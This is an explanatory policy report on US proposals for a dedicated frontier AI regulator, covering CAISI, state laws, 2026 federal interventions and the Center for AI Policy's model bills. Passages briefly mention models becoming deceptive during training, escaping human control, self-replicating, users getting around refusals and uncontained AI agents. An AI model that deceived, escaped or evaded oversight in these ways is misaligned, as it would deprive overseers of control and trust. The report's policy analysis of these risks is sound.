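# Proposals by AI Safety Advocates for a Dedicated US Frontier AI Agency

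## What would a frontier AI agency do, and who does that work now?

A frontier AI agency is a proposed federal body whose main job would be to regulate the most capable AI models in the United States. Congress has not created one. As of December 2026, a small office in the Commerce Department tests some of these models by agreement with their developers. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers to document how they manage severe risks. The White House has also intervened in the release of particular models without a new statute authorizing it to do so.

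Most of the pressure for such an agency comes from people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Researchers set out an early version of the idea in the July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation". The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group active from 2023 to 2025, drafted model bills for lawmakers in 2024 and 2025. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, published a plan in 2024 that the State Department had commissioned. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group launched in March 2024, and ControlAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also have plans.

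### Frontier models and their possible regulators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, defines them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Which models meet this definition changes as the technology improves, but companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. Most bills therefore use the amount of computation that goes into training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, traces the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP through Biden's 2023 executive order, a vetoed California bill and a 2026 House discussion draft. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower.

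The FLOP count is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. De Mooy points out that a company can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold, that better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and that further training that uses little computation can change what a finished model can do. She would keep a compute threshold as a first screen and add direct tests for dangerous capabilities.

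A sectoral regulator oversees one industry or one type of harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic software as a medical device, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its chatbot. Both apply laws that predate modern AI, and both usually deal with a model when it is part of a product or practice they already oversee. Advocates think this leaves the model itself without a regulator. A dedicated agency would oversee the model, whatever its use.

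Congress could make a frontier AI agency independent of the cabinet departments, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Lawmakers tend to choose that form when they want to limit the president's influence over decisions about individual companies. They could instead create an office inside a department, like the FDA, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Such an office can use its department's staff and legal powers, and its head answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Congress could also forgo a dedicated agency and divide the duties among existing ones. The federal government's 2026 arrangements for frontier models mostly follow this approach, with the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sharing the lead.

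### From reports to halts

The choice of building matters less than the powers Congress puts in it. They run roughly from weak to strong:

| Power | What the regulator may do | Example from another industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving reports | Make developers disclose test results, plans or accidents | Banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury |
| Setting standards | Define the tests and safeguards that developers must meet | Federal safety standards for new cars |
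| Inspecting | Send examiners to look at records, staff practices and models | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Requiring permits | Forbid a step, such as training or release, until the regulator agrees | FDA approval of new drugs |
| Ordering a halt | Stop a training run or pull a released model | The Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of an aircraft type |

The details can change this ranking. For example, a permit is a much lighter burden if the regulator's silence counts as consent. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want to require a licence, or permit, from a designated government body for every frontier model. The licence would be based on an audit by an approved outside firm, and the audit would count as approved after a set time, much as US company mergers can go ahead if the antitrust authorities do not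 act by a deadline. De Mooy also wants release to be the default when a review period ends, unless the regulator names its legal authority and gives reasons for continuing to block the model.

Proposals for inspection vary just as widely. The examiners might be civil servants or employees of independent verification organisations, which are private auditors approved by the government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, calls for dedicated examiners inside the companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. They would check safeguards against a published scale of hazard levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Standards usually have to come before inspection, because examiners without an agreed scale can only offer their opinions.

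### Who does the work in December 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing to a federal frontier AI office. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. In that order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration later renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety".

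The office survived, though, and its testing grew. In May, Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released to the public. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it that month, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged it underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts.

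CAISI can examine a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot delay a release if the results look bad. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI neither covered every frontier company nor provided for publishing the results. De Mooy cites reports that in June the administration told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments. In the table's terms, CAISI receives voluntary reports and helps develop voluntary standards.

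Binding rules come from the states. California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025 and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December; Illinois followed in 2026 with S.B. 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares these laws with bills elsewhere and with European rules, and identifies a common core of requirements. A developer must assess its model for severe risks, take measures against them, describe its tests and planned responses to danger in a document called a safety framework, and publish at least a redacted version. The American bills generally set the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

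The history of these laws suggests how much regulation is politically feasible. California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Earlier versions of S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement from the final versions. Illinois kept it, and its law is the first to require annual audits for large models. The states therefore mostly use the weaker powers in the table, though Illinois has some private inspection, and none of them requires permits.

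Even these laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal statute that would preempt (displace) state laws on the same subject.

### The executive branch acts without a new statute

The administration began 2026 opposed to regulating AI models. It changed course in response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April to only a small group of partners because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was considering a process in which developers would release future models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

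The order Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for government review, as Semafor reported in *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), and the final version allowed up to 30. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose with the government. All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

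Ten days later, on the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model already on general release. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the evidence against Fable 5 as a verbal account of one narrow method for getting round its safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government did not publish its letter to the company for comparison.

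The directive's legal basis is therefore partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a given export. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one this broadly, against every foreign national in the world.

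The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and promised the government access to future models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Fox Business article *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

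On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said openly that the government had asked for this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch. De Mooy counted around 100 organisations with early access, granted under unpublished criteria. CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said the government now chose which companies would see new models first. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's wording.

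The voluntary framework is still not public. The White House announced on 3 August that it was final but did not release its text, testing metrics or start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. On 29 September Trump signed a further order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and announced an accord with industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. By then a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the framework's records and reached an agreement with the government. But by early November the administration had still declined to hand over the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to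 Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Licensing in practice

Conner argues that several steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. The government sets a standard that models must meet, has a say in who gets them early, and influences when the public gets them. A company that considers refusing knows what happened to Anthropic. Beier and MacCarthy call this a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". The view is not confined to people who want more regulation. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed the June order, and in *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) liked the order for sparing most models a "federal permission slip", but warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets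 Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that the review could become a gate that favours established companies.

The label seems a fair description of how Anthropic and OpenAI had to behave in the summer of 2026. But it rests on only two episodes, and the link between them is an inference: OpenAI cited a government request, and Conner, not OpenAI, added the fear of being treated as Anthropic was. The label describes the law less well. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security in June that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible statute behind it. Export control law does give the Commerce Department a licensing power, but Congress wrote it to govern what leaves the country, and it contains no safety test for AI models.

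The federal government has used the strongest power in the table against one company and something close to a permit against another, but in De Mooy's reading it cannot make a developer hand over a model for testing without invoking the Defense Production Act. A developer that loses a decision has no published standard to cite and no set route of appeal. In its statement objecting to the June directive, Anthropic asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" through which the government could block unsafe releases. Just Security's analysis of the directive concluded that, without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have nothing to use except further private letters of the same kind.

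## Why do advocates think sectoral regulators are not enough?

The argument for regulating frontier models directly, whatever industry uses them, predates the interventions of 2026 by about three years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) presents an early and detailed version. Its 24 authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. According to a note on the first page, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

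"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines a frontier model partly by danger, as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper takes the view that no model deployed at the time had reached that level, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

### The 2023 paper

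Advocates argue that three problems make frontier models hard to regulate. One is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly (advocates acknowledge that other researchers dispute this). Nobody can test for every possible skill, and a finished model can gain new ones when users train it further, connect it to other software or find better ways to prompt it. Rules for a few safety-critical industries may therefore not cover the users who cause harm.

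Misuse of a released model is also hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. The developer often cannot tell whether a request is harmful, because a copywriter and a propagandist may ask for nearly the same text.

Finally, capabilities spread beyond the developers that create them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse a model than build one. When Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

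The authors conclude that regulation has to cover a model's development, release and later changes. They say fairly little against sectoral regulators, writing that rules for particular sectors can be valuable but "will likely leave a subset of the high severity and ...".

They suggest three building blocks for a regulatory system:

- **Standard-setting.** Safety researchers, academics, companies and consumer representatives would work out safety standards, which governments could later make binding.
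- **Registration and reporting.** Developers would tell the regulator what they are building, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Gillian Hadfield, one of the 24, has since returned to this idea. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration as part of the legal machinery that governments need in order to produce good rules.
- **Enforcement.** Options run from voluntary certification, which the authors expect to be insufficient, through fines to permits.

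Under the proposed standards, a developer would first test its model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the work. The results would determine how the developer could release the model. A model with no severe risk would need no extra restrictions, and one with uncertain results might need close monitoring for a year or so. A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not control a severe risk, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment every few months, because users keep discovering new abilities.

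The authors would reserve permits for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they thought permits could be excessive for the models of 2023. A permit for release might not be enough, because companies use models internally before releasing them, so the authors also consider a permit for development. That permit could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. American law has precedents: people who test experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

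By 2026 the condition for permits looked easier to meet. The paper gives "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" as an example of a sufficiently dangerous ability, and Anthropic restricted Mythos because of this kind of ability.

The paper refers to a "supervisory authority" but does not propose a new agency, and in a footnote the authors "do not here opine on which new or existing agencies would be best". A shorter summary by three of the authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, lists as open questions whether a new American regulator was needed and whether permits were warranted yet. In the full paper, the authors admit that their definition of frontier models is too imprecise for a statute. They also assume that these models will stay expensive to build, and say that if millions of people could make one, governments might do better to regulate how the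 models are used.

### From frontier rules to one regulator

The case for a single frontier regulator therefore needs arguments beyond those in the paper. Several people have made these arguments, including some who have not called for a new agency.

Some of the danger arises before any customer uses the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that if models become deceptive, they will probably do so during training, and that the businesses that later use them will have little ability to notice. It also describes a scenario in which a developer uses a flawed model to build its successors or guard its own systems, spreading the flaw through the company before anyone buys a product. ARI's October 2026 framework would address this stage by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal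 would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

In testimony to a House subcommittee, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that policy should focus on what AI systems do in the world, because rules about how companies build them treat new products as "guilty until proven innocent" (Thierer, 2024). This approach works well for software that scores loan applications, where an agency can find mistakes and order corrections, but much less well if the first harmful output is a successful attack on a power grid. Under Thierer's principle, advocates still have to show that such an attack is a realistic prospect, since many of the drawbacks of early intervention are certain.

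One frontier model also serves many industries, usually through a chatbot or a general interface that other companies build into their own products. The FDA, bank regulators and transport regulators could each discover the same fault in the model separately, but only the developer could fix it. One could infer that a single regulator should deal with the developer on everyone's behalf, but Anderljung and colleagues say only that dealing with problems upstream could help smaller companies build on the models with confidence.

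Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation rejected a national AI regulator in May 2023, after senators had discussed one at a hearing. She argued that no single agency regulates all human decisions and none should regulate all AI, because harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in healthcare. She added that the United States never created a federal internet agency. This is a strong objection to the general AI licensing body the senators were discussing, but it mostly does not apply to an agency that checks a few models for severe risks and leaves loans and diagnoses to the existing regulators. It still has some force, because the new agency would have to hire or borrow biologists to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. Congress would also have to divide responsibilities between the agencies, as AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* points out,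 because existing agencies already have authority over particular uses of the same models.

The argument about expertise bears most directly on how many regulators there should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical expertise in government to stay scarce and warn against spreading it thinly, so they argue that the law should cover only the largest developers. Their reasoning could reasonably be extended to putting the experts in one office, because a dozen agencies competing for the same few specialists would probably each end up with too few. A central team that lends its staff to other agencies might work just as well. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists new regulators, stronger existing ones and partnerships with outside experts as possible ways to fill the gap in expertise.

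The last argument is that a developer that delays a model bears most of the cost itself, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Anderljung and colleagues call for guardrails against such "negative externalities" and doubt that self-regulation will be enough. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into internal use. This is a good argument for binding rules, but not for choosing one enforcer over another.

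### A dangerous model with no customers

Suppose a developer gives a new model to its own engineers before selling or announcing it, and they find that it can break into well-defended networks without help. The FDA reviews medical devices and bank examiners oversee banks, so neither would review a model used only inside the company that built it. CAISI could test the model only if the company agreed, and no state frontier law would require the company to get permission to keep running it.

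In LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from 2024, the think tank's lawyers looked for federal laws that might reach frontier models. Applied to this example, the most promising ones give the following results:

| Law | Who could act | Possible action | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Commerce Department | Demand test results and details of security | The renewal in force in 2024 ran only to September 2025 |
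| Export control law | Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners may use the model | Leaves American staff free to use it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | Block dealings with foreign countries or nationals | The emergency must come largely from abroad |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Federal Trade Commission | Sue over practices likely to injure consumers | The model has no consumers yet |
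| Federal procurement law | Agencies that buy from the company | Put safety conditions in contracts | Does not bind a company that forgoes the contracts |

Export control comes closest to giving regulators the power to stop the model. The rules treat showing controlled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so a letter from the Commerce Department could immediately cut off the access of the company's foreign engineers, as one did at Anthropic in June. The company's American engineers could still continue the work. The rules also generally exempt published software, so they are poorly suited to a developer that posts its model online for anyone to download.

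A president could try to go further under the Defense Production Act and order the company to put other work first, though LawAI thought such an aggressive use of the Act was unlikely. The Federal Trade Commission can also demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging any wrongdoing, but a study does not halt a company's work. LawAI concluded that existing law could not support full oversight of frontier models.

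In this example, the government might never learn of the danger, and if it did, no agency would have clear power to order a pause. Congress has begun to look at how the government would learn of such dangers. A House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). A draft bill from December, the SAFE AI Act, goes much further and would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

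The example makes a better case for a new power than for a new agency, because Congress could give the power to an existing body. In *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of advice to the Congress that took office in 2025, the free-market think tank Competitive Enterprise Institute suggests that national security agencies will often be best placed to deal with bad actors. That seems right for a foreign spy who steals the model, but less convincing for a developer that overestimates its own safeguards, because then there is no bad actor to pursue.

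### Innovation and incumbents

The Competitive Enterprise Institute also opposes any "Department of AI". It expects such a department to slow the technology down, and says permits would most burden start-ups, small companies and open-source developers. Thierer points out that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, and attributes this to a policy of letting people innovate without asking permission first.

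A high threshold would address much of the complaint about small companies. Anderljung and colleagues expected frontier models to need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computation, so the rules would apply to only a "handful" of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research.

They also dispute that regulating uses of AI would burden companies less than a frontier law would. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have regulated AI in "high-risk" decisions such as hiring. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. This is only one bill, and it was badly drafted, but it would have burdened far more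 companies than a frontier law would.

The high threshold helps open-source developers less. Anderljung and colleagues want companies to be able to withdraw a model quickly if new dangers appear, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator that enforced this standard would probably delay or prevent some open releases at the frontier, which would hurt small companies that build on free models. Delays to closed models would also affect their customers. Critics can reasonably ask how much these delays would improve safety. By November 2026 some critics were arguing about how much regulation to accept. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favoured light-touch legislation that would deal with the core concerns.

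Limiting the agency to a few companies probably makes regulatory capture more likely. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and a frontier agency would deal mainly with perhaps ten developers that employ most of the people qualified to work for it. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, warns that permits can become a "competitive moat" around established companies. A rival that grew large enough to threaten them would have to get its first permit under rules they had helped to shape. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and suggest independent experts, financial help with compliance for smaller developers, and waiting periods before regulators can take industry jobs. These measures should help, but they also cost money or make recruitment harder. Their paper illustrates the difficulty, since some of its authors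 worked for companies it proposed to regulate, and the three who wrote the summary called suspicion on this point "healthy".

A narrow remit does not solve the problem of unreliable tests either. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough for a government to set fixed safety rules. He would have CAISI identify the safest current practices and shield developers who match them from liability under state law. The 2023 paper also describes testing methods as immature. This matters most for permits, because a permit certifies to the public that a model is acceptably safe. It matters less for inspections, because an inspector does not need a perfect test to find that a company has ignored its own alarming results.

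### Two lessons from 2026

The federal interventions of 2026 gave both sides new arguments, and many people concluded that a statute would be better than improvisation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", while agreeing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The writer at the Foundation for American Innovation suspected that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to win approval. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear in October which models the unpublished federal framework covered. A statute could fix this by requiring published tests, deadlines, written reasons for decisions and a way to appeal.

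Others saw a warning about permits themselves. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the government can block a company's revenue, an administration can extract concessions, which could come to include control over what models may output. The 2023 paper raises the same possibility, mentioning "narrow political interests" and authoritarian governments. The risk is greater when only a few companies are regulated, because a president can easily single one out.

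The second lesson does not cancel the first, because the government cut off Anthropic's models without any permit law. A statute would give a permit system the legal authority that, as Heath noted in Just Security, it now lacks. In exchange, Congress could include protections that the June directive lacked. Liccardo wants firewalls against political influence at CAISI. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

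Whether this is a good bargain depends largely on what happens to the government's existing powers. If Congress created a careful permit process but left the Commerce Department free to send private export-control letters, an administration that lost a case under the new rules could use those letters instead. Hashim and colleagues report that all three main frontier bills before Congress in December 2026 would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department.

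## How would the Center for AI Policy's agency work?

CAIP drafted its proposed regulator as detailed statutory text, including prison terms. The group began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. That August, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, by its chief executive, Thomas Larsen (2023), described the group's focus as building a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. It already proposed a federal authority with the same main powers: tracking hardware, licensing advanced systems and shutting down development in an emergency.

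On 9 April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that congressional offices could use in whole or in part. CAIP's announcement, *Release* (2024), calls it model legislation and names no senator, but a web article, *The Dawn of Regulation*, wrongly presents it as a Senate proposal led by Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) notes that the bill corresponds to one part of Gladstone AI's plan.

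### The 2024 agency

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary in many posts. The extra pay is meant to attract people with technical skills, but the ban on recent developer employees would keep many of them out of senior jobs. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB*, worried about revolving doors but thought the restrictions might be too harsh.

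The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Systems covered | Developer's duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low concern | At first, those with less than 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At first, those with at least 10²⁴ FLOP that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
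| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would write deployment rules within 30 months |

The 10²⁴ threshold is a hundredth of the usual American one, and Mowshowitz thought it too low. He also read the top tier as effectively a ban. When writing rules for that tier, the agency would have to consider factors such as whether a developer has mathematical proof, which nobody can currently supply, that its system is robustly aligned (that it reliably does what people intend).

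A high-concern system would need four permits. The hardware permit would cover a specific collection of chips, and the training permit would cover one system, whose features the developer must declare in advance. The third would allow the developer to possess one set of model weights, and the deployment permit would cover one finished model and a stated group of users. A substantial change to any of these would require a new application. Developers of specialised tools for tasks such as weather forecasting or fraud detection could use a fast-track form of under two pages. A grandfather clause would cover existing systems.

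Officials would score each application against a list of criteria. For a training permit, they would consider whether the developer can predict the system's capabilities, how the developer would respond if those predictions failed, and how it would stop the model from escaping during training. For deployment, they would consider the evidence of alignment, the plan for shutting the system down, and the risk that the system could replicate itself or help make a biological weapon. They would also consider the applicant's resources and reputation. The agency could make approval conditional on outside audits, liability insurance or limits on computation.

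Three judges, picked at random from a pool that the agency's head appoints, would decide each case with help from private technical evaluators. They would have 60 days, although the drafters anticipated that the agency might sometimes lack the capacity to meet that target. A developer that lost could go to a standing appeals board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought that giving developers these extra chances protected the wrong side. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst error, he argued, but here the worst error is approving a dangerous model.

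### Penalties and emergency powers

The 2024 bill would make developers strictly liable for harm, except in cases of genuine error, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The government and private parties could sue, and courts could award punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by pointing out that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment.

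Some violations would be felonies carrying 10 to 25 years in prison, including training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and defying an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this creates, because a developer that expects a refusal would face a lighter penalty if it never applied.

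The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take other steps consistent with the Act that the agency's head considered necessary against an imminent major risk. Mowshowitz, who says he hates states of emergency, defended these very broad powers by asking what else a president should do about an imminent threat from an AI system, and suggested that presidents would act anyway under some other name. The Commerce Department's use of an export-control letter against Anthropic in June 2026 gives this argument some support, though officials were dealing with a much smaller danger than the one Mowshowitz had in mind.

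### One developer under both bills

Suppose a mid-sized company plans a final training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and expects to spend $30 million on training. The model would be well behind the frontier, so under the 2024 bill it would start out as medium concern. The company would have to register who will train the model, where and why they will train it, and the maximum computation they will use. It would also have to supply the model's final benchmark scores. This requirement puzzled Mowshowitz because the model would not exist yet.

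Every month the company tests the unfinished model on the agency's benchmarks. The model scores 52% on one benchmark, then 67%, then 81%. A score of 80% makes it a high-concern model, so the company must report the result and stop training.

To resume, the company needs a training permit and a hardware permit. It presumably also needs a permit for the weights of the half-trained model it already holds, and later another to deploy the finished model. If it applied for these four permits one after another and every panel took the full 60 days, the decisions would take 240 days, not counting revisions and appeals. So a company whose model scores 78% would have a strong reason to keep its score below 80%. The bill would make deliberately lowering a benchmark score a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application.

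Under CAIP's second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, the same company could continue its work, and the score of 81% would have no effect. The bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as those who make narrow systems with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

If the company had spent $1.5 billion, it would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit. The office could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit, or refuse the permit if the audit did not satisfy it.

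The higher threshold spares small companies, but it makes the bill depend, like the 2023 paper, on dangerous models staying expensive. CAIP's announcement of the 2025 bill mentions a permit only for deployment, whereas the 2024 bill would have stopped the company in the middle of training. If "deployment" means release to customers, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before needing government approval. The government might then be able to intervene only through the emergency powers, which CAIP kept.

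### Why CAIP turned to private auditors

In May 2025, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, explained the change as partly political. He called the new version "more Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less for "bureaucracy and administrative law". By then, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress.

He also argued that auditors need legal backing. Some developers already let outside evaluators test their models, but the evaluators have little bargaining power because no law requires companies to admit them. Companies often give them too little time and a preview version that lacks the product's full capabilities. If the law required an audit, and a federal office could block deployment when the audit looked inadequate, auditors could insist on proper access and report what they found. The argument depends on the office as much as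 on the auditors, because without it a developer could choose the most accommodating firm and nobody could reject the result.

The office would be small, so it would depend heavily on the quality of its staff. Green-Lowe wanted it to have special powers to recruit technical experts and pay them a salary that "isn't woefully below market". A separate team would track trends in AI hardware and software for the rest of the government. Wholesalers would report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centres would have to meet security standards and identify their customers.

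Part of the agency's purpose was to make a later halt to AI development possible. Green-Lowe said CAIP was not asking for a pause, and that congressional staff responded to the idea with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". But he thought the government should be able to order one. He said the government had no list of the country's data centres in 2025, and would need at least several months to hire experts and collect data before it could tell any company to stop. He was open about this purpose, and readers who oppose a pause may distrust the bill because of it.

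CAIP's 2025 version also narrowed the right to sue. Private parties could sue only as a group that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, though the federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks. Green-Lowe saw liability as a complement to permits because developers know things about their models that the government never will, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to act on that knowledge.

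In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP conceded that the bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It also offered to help congressional offices that wanted only a small part of the bill.

### Objections to particular clauses

The 2024 text drew the sharpest criticism. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. Mowshowitz reports that Chilson singled out the section on rulemaking.

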